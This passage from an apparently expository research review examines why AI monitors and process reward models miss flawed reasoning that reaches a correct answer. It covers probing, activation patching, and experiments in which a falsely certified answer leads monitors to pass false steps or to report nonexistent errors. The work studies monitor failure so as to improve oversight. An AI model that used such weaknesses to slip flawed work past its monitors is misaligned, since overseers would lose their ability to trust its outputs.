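If both figures for gpt-oss-20B describe similar solutions, the probe must have detected at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted. The model's activations on those solutions therefore contained a usable sign of the shuffling.

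Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that models can detect shuffled or missing steps, and think that answer confirmation bias overrides the detection. But a model could also represent the odd order correctly and not consider it a fault. GPT-5.4 wrote that the order of one shuffled solution was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. A probe can't distinguish these explanations, because it shows what information is present and not how the model uses it.

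When questions were missing a necessary premise, by contrast, the probe did about as well as the models themselves, at 66% to 78%, which suggests that the models often fail to detect the omission.

The researchers also used probes to estimate, as the models wrote their evaluations, the probability that a solution was valid. For solutions that gpt-oss-20B wrongly accepted, this estimate started near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. The rise is consistent with a gradual shift towards acceptance, but it would also occur if the probe were tracking a verdict that the model was still forming.

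### Changing the answer inside the model

Probes show correlations. To test for a cause, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another run. They did this in four steps:

1. Take a flawed solution with a right answer that the model had accepted.
2. Make a copy in which only the answer differs, by adding 1 to it.
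3. Run the model on the copy and save its activations at the answer.
4. Run the model on the original solution, but insert the saved activations at the answer, and let it write its evaluation.

The model then processes the same flawed reasoning with the internal signal of a wrong answer. If its verdict changes from correct to incorrect, the answer's representation influenced the verdict. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed with this method and with replacing the answer in the text.

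| Model | Answer replaced in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Patching all layers changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts, about as many as changing the text did. Patching only the layer where the probe had worked best still had a noticeable effect. This is good evidence that these models' verdicts depend on the answer.

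If a model rejects a flawed solution after its right answer is changed to a wrong one, that is weak evidence that the right answer had hidden the flaw. Any competent grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, even a grader that had noticed the flaw earlier and forgiven it. The model would have to identify the flaw after the change, not just reject the solution, to show that the right answer had been hiding it.

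In one published example, gpt-oss-20B accepted a circular algebra solution ending in 21a⁵. After the patch, the model rejected the solution because it got 22a⁵ where the solution had 21a⁵. The model had detected the wrong coefficient, not the circular argument, but the researchers still labeled this a strict rejection. The reported rise in strict rejections after patching therefore includes cases where the model detected only the wrong answer.

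The results for individual flaws are ambiguous in the same way. Patching changed between 40% and 67% of verdicts for each flaw and model tested, with no significant difference between flaws. Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer contributes to the failure whatever the flaw is. But we would also expect similar rates if the models were just noticing the wrong answer, because noticing it doesn't depend on the flaw.

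### Is it the answer or the flaw?

A related weakness of the original comparison between right and wrong answers is that the two sets contain different flaws. The wrong-answer solutions contain ordinary mistakes, such as calculating 18,000 − 3,000 as 12,000, whereas many of the right-answer solutions contain no false statement.

Process reward models are a useful check because they score each step using only the text up to that point, before the final answer appears. Sun and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which flagged 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with right answers. For the solutions with wrong answers, its average lowest score fell below the rejection threshold less than halfway through. The model had therefore detected many of those errors before the wrong answer appeared, so at least part of the gap must arise because the errors themselves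 are easier to spot.

Missing steps are the clearest case where strictness matters. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip and stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution says that he has 40 miles left after the first stop, so he travelled 25 miles between the stops. It omits the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission but gave full marks, on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally. Many teachers would do the same. This trace would also count as clean under the labelling rules of Yeadon and colleagues.

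The prompt is only partly clear about how strict the graders should be. The rubric lists "logical leaps" among the reasons for a low grade, but none of the six examples shows a missing step. One example shows a solution with its steps in the wrong order and gives it only 1 out of 3, so a model that gives full marks to a shuffled solution is not following a clear instruction. The open models also did badly with a shorter prompt that told them to reject any solution with logical gaps, even if the answer was right. Leniency probably explains some of the failures on missing steps, but it does not explain the other failures well.

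Studying natural errors avoids some of these problems. Judging from the averages in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, monitors that weren't given the answer flagged about 35% of clean traces, 52% of flawed traces with correct answers and 65% of traces with wrong answers.

The monitors therefore missed more errors when the answer was right, but the gap of about 13 points is much smaller than most of the gaps for inserted flaws. Some of the gap may reflect how serious the errors were. The monitors caught about 45% of errors that the solver repaired or that concerned a side claim, 57% of numerical or algebraic errors that left the answer unchanged, and 88% of the errors in the two traces whose arguments failed. Two traces are too few to show that monitors reliably catch such errors, but they don't suggest that a right answer always hides a broken argument.

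Sun and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training that rewards models for right answers. This is plausible, since such training gives a model a lot of practice at finding answers and much less at criticising arguments. But the researchers acknowledge they didn't test it. Testing it would require training otherwise similar models with different rewards and comparing how they grade. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 did much better than the other models on missing premises and shuffled steps, and the researchers speculate that some developers may already have found ways to improve grading.

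### Step labels made from final answers

Process reward models can also come to depend on answers through their training labels. Developers often create these labels with the Math-Shepherd method, Monte Carlo estimation, which scores a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried this at a large scale. They took about 500,000 problems, generated six to eight solutions for each, and continued every step eight times. They then used two kinds of label:

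- soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / 8
- hard label = correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise incorrect

If a model recovers from a false step with probability q in each continuation, the chance that the false step gets a hard label of "correct" is:

- P(false step labelled correct) = 1 − (1 − q)⁸

This is 57% with q = 0.1 and 83% with q = 0.2. A model that is good at noticing and repairing mistakes will therefore produce many wrong labels. Sun and colleagues suspect that this happens especially often when steps are missing or shuffled, because a strong solver can easily fill them in or reorder them.

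Requiring more continuations to succeed would remove some of these wrong labels but create others, because on a hard problem a model may rarely reach the right answer even from a correct step. Zhang and colleagues found that performance got worse as they raised the threshold, so they recommend calling a step incorrect only if every continuation fails.

They also tested process reward models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain an error. Most of the open models located the error less than half the time. Across all 521 solutions, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B succeeded about 14% of the time and Skywork-PRM-7B about 17%. Their own 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models, trained on labels that Monte Carlo estimation and a language-model judge agreed on, reached about 56% and 66%.

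These low rates don't by themselves show that right answers hide errors, because many of the models are also bad at finding errors when the answer is wrong. Subtracting the 521 cases from the results for all flawed solutions separates the two. The table does this for two models that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on the human labels in PRM800K and the other on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. It gives the share of errors that each located:

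| | Human labels, wrong answer | Human labels, right answer | Monte Carlo labels, wrong answer | Monte Carlo labels, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48% | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| OlympiadBench | 37% | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Omni-MATH | 31% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

The model trained on human labels detected errors about as well when the final answer was right as when it was wrong. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels found at most about half as many errors when the answer was right. It had probably learned to predict what its labels measure, which is whether a step leads to the right answer. A model that does this will correctly give a high score to a false step that still leads to the right answer. Seeing the right answer first can't explain the result, because the model scores each step before the conclusion appears.

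The two training sets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Some counts are very small, with only three errors found among the 259 right-answer cases from Omni-MATH.

### From scoring steps to predicting outcomes

The usual test for process reward models, best-of-N, encourages this dependence. The reward model chooses one of N solutions, and the choice counts as a success if the final answer is right. A reward model can therefore score lower for correctly rejecting a flawed solution that has the right answer.

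Zhang and colleagues found that the two kinds of test gave opposite rankings of training labels. In a best-of-8 test, the model trained on their Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. But the model trained on human labels was clearly better at finding false steps in ProcessBench, despite having less than a third as much training data.

Zhang and colleagues also checked which step in each solution received the lowest score. For four open models (both versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score often determines whether the solution is selected. The researchers conclude that these models have shifted from judging the process towards judging the outcome.

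A model that predicts success accurately would also be expected to give low final scores to failing solutions, because there is some chance of recovery early on but none once the wrong answer is on the page. This supports their conclusion about what the models measure, although it doesn't show that best-of-N testing caused the drift. They also found that for models trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score alone was better for choosing solutions than the product or minimum of all the steps' scores. For models trained with human labels or a language-model judge, the product and minimum worked better.

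### Too much credit for false steps

Reward models can also accept false steps for a reason unrelated to the answer. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues call this overcrediting in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). They report that on PRMBench, another benchmark for step-level judgements, Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 79% of the incorrect steps. GenPRM-7B accepted only 26% of them, but it also rejected almost half of the correct steps.

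They attribute the problem mainly to imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of step labels are positive, although only 14.2% of complete solutions are correct. Most wrong solutions contain several good steps before the first bad one. Standard training treats each step as a separate yes-or-no prediction, so a model that can't tell whether a step is correct does best by giving it about a 73% chance of being correct. With a threshold of 50%, it would accept every such step.

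This could also explain why process reward models pass subtle flaws in solutions with right answers. The same explanation applies to models trained on human labels, so replacing Monte Carlo labels wouldn't be enough to fix the problem. Agrawal and colleagues instead trained a model to score a correct step above an incorrect one in the same context, which reduced the share of incorrect steps it accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%.

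They also show why generating more solutions doesn't compensate for a lenient reward model. Suppose a share p of solutions is sound, and the reward model accepts every sound solution and a share α of the unsound ones. As the number of solutions grows, the chance that the selected one is sound approaches:

- p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

If half of the solutions are sound and the reward model accepts half of the unsound ones, this limit is 67%. A reward model that wrongly rejected half of the sound solutions but never accepted an unsound one would have no such limit, because with enough attempts it would accept a sound one.

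## What changes when the monitor is given the correct answer?

Giving a monitor the correct answer helps it catch nearly every trace with a wrong answer, raise fewer false alarms and find the false step more often. But the most direct evidence shows no improvement in detecting false steps in traces that reach the right answer.

Researchers often give monitors the correct answer when testing them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, takes its prompts from the MonitorBench benchmark. One prompt gives the monitor the correct answer and has it judge whether a model used a guess from the user as a reason for reaching that answer. Such a test measures how well a monitor performs with information it may not have in actual use.

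### Three prompts for the same traces

Yeadon and colleagues had their eight monitors check the same physics traces under three conditions:

- **No answer.** The prompt says that the monitor will not see the reference answer or learn whether the trace's answer is correct. It has to judge from the problem and the physics.
- **Unverified answer.** The prompt shows a "proposed" answer that may be right or wrong. The monitor should treat it as orientation only and verify each step on its own merits.
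- **Certified answer.** The prompt gives the reference answer and describes it as "known correct". The monitor can use it for help, but its task is still to find the first false step, "not merely to check whether the final answer matches".

The unverified answer is in fact the reference answer, so monitors in the last two conditions receive the same answer but differ in how much they can trust it. Both prompts warn that a solution can reach a correct answer and still contain a false step.

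The unverified-answer prompt gives a stronger warning, that agreement with the proposed answer is not evidence of sound reasoning. (This overstates the case, since 84% of the traces with right answers had no false step.) Any difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the words "known correct" or from the weaker warning that accompanies them.

### The overall gain

The monitors' mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 with no answer to 0.712 with an unverified answer and 0.796 with a certified one. Nearly half of the gain came with the unverified answer, even though the prompt told monitors not to rely on it. Exact localisation rose less, from 0.261 to 0.291 and then 0.379, and most of that gain came with certification.

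Even with the certified answer, monitors on average scored lower than the program that only compares conclusions (0.888), because they still flagged about 24% of clean traces.

The choice of monitor also mattered more than access to the answer. Fable 5 scored 0.844 without the answer, higher than the average monitor scored with a certified answer. Even with the certified answer, the best and worst of the eight monitors differed by 0.272.

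### Where the gain comes from

Splitting the traces by type shows that the certified answer had very different effects:

| | Traces | No answer | Certified answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on wrong-answer traces | 83 | 0.652 | 0.951 | +0.299 |
| Recall on flawed correct-answer traces | 24 | 0.521 | 0.438 | −0.083 |
| Specificity on clean traces | 130 | 0.655 | 0.757 | +0.102 |

Total recall is an average of the two recall figures, weighted by the number of traces:

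- total recall = (83 × wrong-answer recall + 24 × flawed correct-answer recall) / 107

This gives a total of 0.62 with no answer and 0.84 with the certified answer, a rise of about 0.21. The wrong-answer traces add 0.23 and the flawed correct-answer traces subtract 0.02. The monitors improved only on traces with wrong answers, so a reader who saw only the total would wrongly conclude that they had become much better at finding flawed reasoning in general.

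The 0.159 gain in balanced accuracy divides in the same way. About 0.116 comes from wrong-answer traces and 0.051 from fewer false alarms, while flawed correct-answer traces reduce the gain by 0.009.

The change in total recall therefore depends on the share of flawed traces that have right answers. If half of them did, the same changes would raise total recall by only 0.11. If all of them did, total recall would fall. This share is nearly the same in ProcessBench as in the physics set, so total recall would rise by a similar amount on ProcessBench if monitors behaved the same way.

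Giving the monitors the certified answer made their recall on wrong-answer traces much more similar, with all eight between 0.855 and 0.988. Qwen2.5-72B improved by about 50 percentage points, from 36% without the answer. A monitor can catch these traces by comparing the trace's answer with the certified one, without following the physics.

Yeadon and colleagues make the same point with Qwen3-32B, which reached a recall of 0.962 on these traces, close to Fable 5's 0.988. They contrast these similar recalls with the two monitors' balanced accuracies without the answer, which differ by more than 0.3. This is a little misleading because the monitors' overall sensitivities were already similar (0.676 and 0.726). Qwen3-32B's main weakness was flagging most clean traces, which recall doesn't measure. Qwen2.5-72B's jump is better evidence that comparing answers can make up for a weak ability to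 find errors.

### Flawed traces with right answers

The fall of 0.083 on flawed correct-answer traces means that monitors caught an average of two fewer of the 24. The 95% interval, from −0.196 to +0.030, includes zero, so the result does not show that certified answers make monitors worse at finding these errors. But the interval counts against a large improvement, because its upper end is 3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gain on wrong-answer traces.

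Recall fell for six monitors, rose slightly for one and stayed the same for one. If recall had been equally likely to rise or fall for each of the seven monitors where it changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The evidence for a decline is weaker than that figure implies, because all the monitors judged the same traces.

The difference between the two types of flawed trace is much more certain. All eight monitors gained more on wrong-answer traces than on flawed traces with correct answers, by an average of 0.382 (interval 0.256 to 0.506). The average difference rose to 0.415 when Yeadon and colleagues left out Fable 5, which they had accidentally consulted on a few labels. A ceiling on the scores can't explain the difference, because the monitors started with more room to improve on the flawed traces with correct answers.

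These 24 traces are still weak evidence for general claims, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of them. All the questions concern physics and related fields. All the errors are ordinary mistakes, and the monitors might respond differently to errors that a model had deliberately hidden.

Most of the 24 errors also did not weaken the argument for the answer. A monitor could therefore arguably be right not to flag them once it can check that the answer is correct, even though the prompt asked for every false step to count. If this explained the fall in recall, recall should have dropped only for harmless errors.

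Recall fell most in the two traces whose arguments failed, by 31 percentage points, equivalent to a drop from 14 correct flags out of 16 to 9. It fell by 9 points for exploratory or repaired errors, 7 points for supplementary claims, and 2 points for numerical or algebraic errors that left the answer unchanged. Two traces are too few to establish that serious errors are especially easy to miss, but they don't support the defence.

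### Fewer flags or better judgement?

Yeadon and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy for only the traces that reached the correct answer, which removes the benefit of spotting a wrong conclusion. Balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 when the monitor was given no answer to 0.597 when it was given the certified one.

When given the certified answer, the monitors flagged fewer of the traces that reached it, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The flag rate fell from about 35% to 24% on traces with sound reasoning and from 52% to 44% on flawed ones. Across all eight monitors, the share of flagged correct-answer traces that were actually flawed rose only from about 22% to 25%, so having the answer made the monitors hardly any better at telling which of these traces were flawed.

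Some of this shift is reasonable. About 45% of all the traces are flawed, but only 16% of those with right answers are. A monitor that learns that the answer is right should therefore require stronger evidence before it reports an error. The calculation is:

- odds of a flaw = (flawed traces / clean traces) × strength of evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely the monitor is to detect it in a flawed trace than in a clean one. Suppose a suspicious-looking step has a strength of 3. If the monitor has no information about the answer, the odds of a flaw are 107/130 × 3, or a 71% chance. If it is told that the answer is right, the odds are 24/130 × 3, or a 36% chance. A monitor that flags traces with more than a 50% chance of a flaw should flag this one in the first case and pass it in the second.

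This explains how a sensible monitor could both raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors. But the argument only applies when the monitor is uncertain about a step. If it has solved 2x − 4 = 6 to get 2x = 10, it has almost conclusive evidence that 2x = −10 is false, and being given |x| = 5 shouldn't change its verdict. A monitor that checks each step would therefore lose few correct detections when it receives the answer, while one that relies on vague suspicion could lose many.

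### Finding the false step

The certified answer also changed where monitors placed their flags. Across the 107 flawed traces, they named these steps:

| | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| A step before the first false one | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| The first false step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| A later step | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| No step | 38.3% | 16.5% |

Much of the improvement came from flagging more traces. With the certified answer, the monitors named a step as flawed in 84% of traces, up from about 62%. When they named a step, they picked the right one 45% of the time, up from 42%.

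The gain is still more than luck, since the chance-corrected skill score also rose, from 0.199 to 0.306. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label agreed on which step was wrong, localisation rose from 38% to 63%. The answer seems to help a great deal when the error is clear.

Late flags became more common, as we would expect if monitors worked backwards from the wrong conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues note that their experiment can't show whether this happened. A late flag may still point to the mistake that determined the answer, as in the falling-body example.

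*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested localisation separately from detection. Six models were asked to name the first false step in solutions that were all incorrect, so a model couldn't improve its score by flagging more traces. One set contained 1,002 attempts at grade-school problems and the other 2,077 solutions from PRM800K. The models received either no reference or a complete correct solution.

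The reference solution helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. GPT-4o improved from 54% to 64% on the grade-school problems and from 39% to 44% on PRM800K. This suggests that a reference can help a model locate an error as well as notice that one exists. Even with the full solution, the best model found only 64% of the first errors in the grade-school attempts and 50% in PRM800K.

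A reference solution may use a different method from the solution under review. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first rewrite the reference solution to follow the student's method, with as few corrections as possible, and then look for the error. This raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 50% to 61%. Most of the other models also improved, but by less.

The mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-72B-Math did worse when given the reference solution. On the grade-school problems, its accuracy fell from 45% with no reference to 30% with the reference solution and 19% with its own rewritten version. It often left the first error in place and added false steps later to make the final answer match the reference. In a published example, knowing the correct answer led the model to write a bad argument for it, although it could solve the same step correctly when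 it worked on the problem by itself.

### References that contain an argument

Yeadon and colleagues supplied only a final answer. A worked solution also lets a grader compare its intermediate steps with those in the trace, which is especially useful for proofs.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares graders based on OpenAI's o3 with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. The grader with neither gave a higher score than the grader with both in more than 60% of cases, and it overscored low-quality proofs by an average of 1.7 points. The researchers think a grader without these materials has trouble judging how much progress a proof has made. o3 also did worse when they replaced the human graders' marking scheme with another one.

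*RefGrader* (2025) accounts for proofs that take different routes by grouping reference solutions and choosing the group most similar to the submitted proof. The grader then looks for errors in the proof itself and for contradictions with the reference. Adding a similar reference solution improved most measures of grading accuracy, even without a detailed marking scheme.

Researchers found similar benefits outside mathematical proofs. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compares how models mark students' work with and without a correct solution. The solution reduced marking errors generally, rather than just correcting a few extreme ones. *ExComm* (2026) gives a reference solution to a critic that checks AI agents' work. Some of the agents' tasks depend on web searches, and the critic lacks the context to judge them without the intermediate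 results.

These studies are good evidence for giving graders a full solution, but they don't show whether it would help with traces that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Srivatsa and colleagues used only wrong solutions. Proof graders assess the whole argument, and their average scores don't separate proofs that reach a correct result by invalid steps from other bad proofs. A direct test would give monitors a worked solution to each physics question and measure recall on the same 24 traces.

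*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) comes closer to separating these cases. Its judges assess the sequences of tool calls that AI agents make, with and without a correct reference sequence. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts at hard tasks, the researchers counted 1,322 instances of "over-anchoring". In each instance, a rule-based program found a fault in the attempt. The judge scored the attempt more generously than the program did when the judge had the reference, but without the reference its score was at most slightly above the program's.

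In the three cases described in detail, the judge without the reference identified the structural flaw, while the judge with the reference accepted the attempt by appealing to the reference. A reference can therefore hide a fault that the same judge would otherwise report. But the researchers selected these cases because they fit that pattern, so these cases don't show whether references hide more faults than they reveal.

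### When the answer is all that matters

For many purposes, knowing whether the final answer is right is enough. *VerifyBench* (2025), for example, asks judges whether a solution answers a mathematics problem correctly. By that standard, a judge is right to accept the flawed |x| trace.

Reference answers are especially useful when the judge can't solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges struggle on questions they can't answer, even when their overall agreement with people looks high. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human annotators more often when given high-quality references than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model.

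*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) likewise finds that references help weaker judges most, in a test of 11 judges on five datasets. References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%, much as monitors converged on wrong-answer physics traces. But agreement is reassuring only if the shared reference is relevant to what the judges are evaluating.

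A reference answer has limits, even for short answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Judges that rely only on a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out. Averaging several such judges doesn't help, because they all rely on the same incomplete reference.

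*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows that the effect of giving a monitor the answer depends heavily on whether the task has a single correct one. In one experiment, judges looked for errors in summaries of articles. A judge given a human-written reference summary but not the article scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither. Two good summaries can contain different facts, so the judge with the reference sometimes treated correct sentences as errors.

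Comparing answers with a reference worked much better on questions with one correct answer. A program that checked answers against the GSM8K answer key was the most precise method in the study. In a smaller experiment with short factual questions, a judge given the reference had a false-positive rate of 4.4%. The researchers note that the rate was low partly because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

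## What happens when the answer it is given is wrong?

A monitor that receives a wrong answer labelled as correct usually accepts it. It passes false steps that lead to that answer and reports errors in sound solutions that reach a different one. The best evidence is an experiment in which Yeadon and colleagues changed only the answer labelled as correct. Other studies also find that model judges follow wrong references, although some judges did not do so on questions they could already answer well.

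### Changing only the certified answer

Seeing the true answer helped the eight physics monitors with traces that reached a wrong answer, but not with flawed traces that reached the correct one. The two sets of traces contain different errors, which could explain some of the gap. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each trace fixed and replaced only the answer in the certified-answer prompt. The prompt still called the answer "known correct" and asked for the first false step.

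They made two kinds of replacement. The question "if 2x − 4 = 6, find x" illustrates both:

- **Matching wrong answer.** The trace goes from 2x = −10 to x = −5, and the prompt certifies −5.
- **Conflicting wrong answer.** The trace goes from 2x = 10 to x = 5, and the prompt certifies −5.

They certified matching wrong answers for 82 of the 83 wrong-answer traces; the remaining trace had no usable final answer. They certified conflicting wrong answers for 50 of the 130 clean traces, using for each a wrong answer that another capable model had given to the same question. They tested seven of the eight monitors, excluding Kimi K3, whose output varies between runs.

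Neither replacement changes whether any step is true. A monitor that judged each step without regard to the answer would give the same verdict before and after, so a consistent change in verdicts must come from the answer. The activation patching described earlier showed this less clearly because it gave the trace a wrong conclusion, which was a new error for the monitor to find.

Yeadon and colleagues also ran the swaps later than the original conditions, so the companies hosting some of the monitors could have updated them in between. But updates would explain the results only if they made all seven monitors more lenient on one set of traces and stricter on another.

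### False steps that monitors stopped reporting

Certifying a matching wrong answer as correct lowered the flag rate by 65.9 percentage points compared with certifying the true answer (95% interval 60.2 to 71.1). Of 571 verdicts, 377 changed from a flag to a pass and one changed from a pass to a flag.

Part of this drop comes from losing useful information, since a monitor given the true answer can see that the trace's conclusion is wrong. But the flag rate was also 0.389 lower (interval 0.333 to 0.447) with the matching wrong answer than with no answer, a comparison that excludes this loss. The reported rates imply that the monitors flagged roughly 95% of these traces with the true answer, 68% with no answer and 29% with the matching wrong answer. They also flagged about a quarter of clean traces when the prompt certified the true answer. So when the certified answer matched the conclusion,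 the monitors flagged traces with false steps only slightly more often than clean ones.

To check whether the monitors had lost only vague suspicions about the final answer, Yeadon and colleagues looked at the 177 cases in which a monitor with no answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The monitors passed 2 of these traces (1.1%) when given the true answer and 98 (55.4%) when given the matching wrong answer. They did not see their earlier verdicts, so they failed to repeat a diagnosis rather than retracting one.

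Some of the 177 hits must have been lucky guesses, and in those cases the monitor had no real diagnosis to abandon. But choosing steps at random would have produced only about 50 hits on these traces, so luck can't account for all 98 passes.

The 1.1% figure is a weaker control than it looks because the true answer contradicts the trace's conclusion, which gives a monitor a new reason to flag the trace even if it no longer detects the false step. Repeating the check with no answer would be a fairer comparison. The seven monitors ran at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable, so most of the diagnoses would probably have stayed the same.

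### Errors reported in sound solutions

When the monitor was given a wrong answer that was certified as correct and conflicted with the trace's answer, its flag rate on clean traces rose by 58.0 percentage points (interval 45.1 to 69.9). Of 333 verdicts, 199 changed from a pass to a flag and six changed from a flag to a pass.

In 165 of the 199 new flags (82.9%), the monitor placed the error at a step before the conclusion. Most of these flags therefore described a specific, nonexistent error in a sound solution, rather than only reporting that the final answer differed from the certified one. A person reading such a flag could easily believe it.

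Nearly all steps are interior, so the 82.9% figure doesn't show that monitors chose interior steps more often than chance. In a ten-step trace, a randomly chosen step would be interior 90% of the time. The prompt also asked for a step number and a sentence naming the specific error, with no clear way to report that an error must exist but couldn't be found.

This result also depends on the labels. If the labellers missed errors in some of the 50 clean traces, some of the new flags could be right.

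The table shows how much each monitor's flag rate changed:

| Monitor | Matching wrong answer, against true answer | Matching wrong answer, against no answer | Conflicting wrong answer, against true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.195 | −0.183 | +0.208 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.561 | −0.232 | +0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.744 | −0.244 | +0.720 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.815 | −0.585 | +0.660 |
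| Grok 4.3 | −0.793 | −0.268 | +0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.720 | −0.573 | +0.633 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −0.787 | −0.641 | +0.658 |

Even strong monitors missed most wrong-answer traces when they were given a wrong answer that matched the trace's. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these traces without an answer but only 19.2% with the matching wrong answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.1% to 26.8%. Both did worse than Qwen2.5-72B did without an answer, and its 36.6% was the lowest rate of any monitor in that condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed least, but only because it flags nearly every trace.

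Fable 5's results for conflicting answers are incomplete because it reached its output limit on 12 of the 50 traces before giving a verdict. It had returned a verdict on every trace when the prompt certified the true answer, so it may have kept looking for an error that wasn't there. Even if it had flagged none of the 12 unfinished traces, its flag rate would have risen by about 0.5. Leaving Fable 5 out changes the average effects only slightly.

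### Is it reasonable to trust a certified answer?

The prompt presents the answer as known to be correct, and the monitor has no reason to expect a trick. Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on the answer is "not necessarily irrational". As calculated earlier, a reliable certificate that matches the conclusion cuts the starting odds of a flaw from 107/130 to 24/130. A monitor that flags a trace when a flaw is more likely than not therefore needs evidence of strength about 1.2 without an answer and about 5.4 with a matching certified one. If the evidence falls between these values, the monitor should flag the trace without the answer but not with it.

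Most monitors' objections were also unreliable. When the panel was not given the answer, only about 22% of its flags on traces that reached the right answer were correct.

This defence works less well for Fable 5, the best monitor. The reported rates imply that roughly 60% to 70% of its flags on right-answer traces were correct, compared with a little over a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Fable 5 should therefore have kept a typical flag even if it fully trusted the certificate, but its flag rate fell by about 77%. The estimate for Fable 5 is rough because it rests on fewer than 20 flags.

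The defence also doesn't cover errors that a monitor can prove, such as the faulty step 2x = −10. If the question is "find x" and the prompt says −5 is correct, the monitor can even show that this answer is wrong by substituting −5 into the original equation.

Hard physics problems rarely allow such a simple check. A monitor might object to a step because it recalls a formula differently, and an answer certified as correct is then a fair reason to doubt the recalled formula. Some of the 98 lost diagnoses probably rested on objections like this. Comparing the monitors' original confidence in the diagnoses they kept and the ones they lost would help show how many.

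The case for flagging a trace is stronger when its answer conflicts with the certified one. A monitor that treats the certificate as correct should flag the trace even if every step looks convincing, because sound steps would have led to the certified answer. But the certificate is no evidence about which step is false, so it doesn't justify blaming a particular one.

Even when a monitor makes reasonable use of the answer it is given, its verdict combines what it found in the steps with what it inferred from the answer. This is a problem for anyone testing monitors, because the score doesn't separate the two.

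### Marking physics answers against false solutions

Yeadon and three co-authors had already found that models defer to wrong references when they mark answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, five models marked 1,151 answers to questions from school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three human markers supplied the reference marks.

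To make the false solutions, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 change each correct one in a simple way, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or multiplying by ten. The table gives each model's average marking error as a share of the available marks:

| Marker | No solution | True solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
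| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every model marked worse with a false solution than with none. The human markers' average error, measured against their own majority verdict, was 0.051.

The clearest cases are the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, where a model's error is the share of marks it withheld. The models withheld about 4% to 12% of the marks when given a correct solution or none, and 29% to 60% when given a wrong one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

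The models still gave these correct answers between 40% and 71% of the marks on average, so they did not defer completely to the false solutions. This helps explain why they still ranked answers fairly well. The average of the five models' marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.885 when the models were given true solutions and 0.772 when they were given false ones, where 1 would mean the same order.

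The models deferred partly because of their instructions, which were to mark strictly by comparison with the supplied solution, though they could give credit for a clearly correct alternative method. They also returned only a mark, without writing out reasoning that might have helped them notice the contradiction. A model that marked down an answer for differing from the supplied one was mostly following instructions. The certified-answer experiment is better evidence that models fail to check reasoning, because its instructions were to look for false steps and not merely compare answers.

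### Judges that overruled the reference

Some judges do reject wrong reference answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges on factual questions from four datasets. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct according to the reference.

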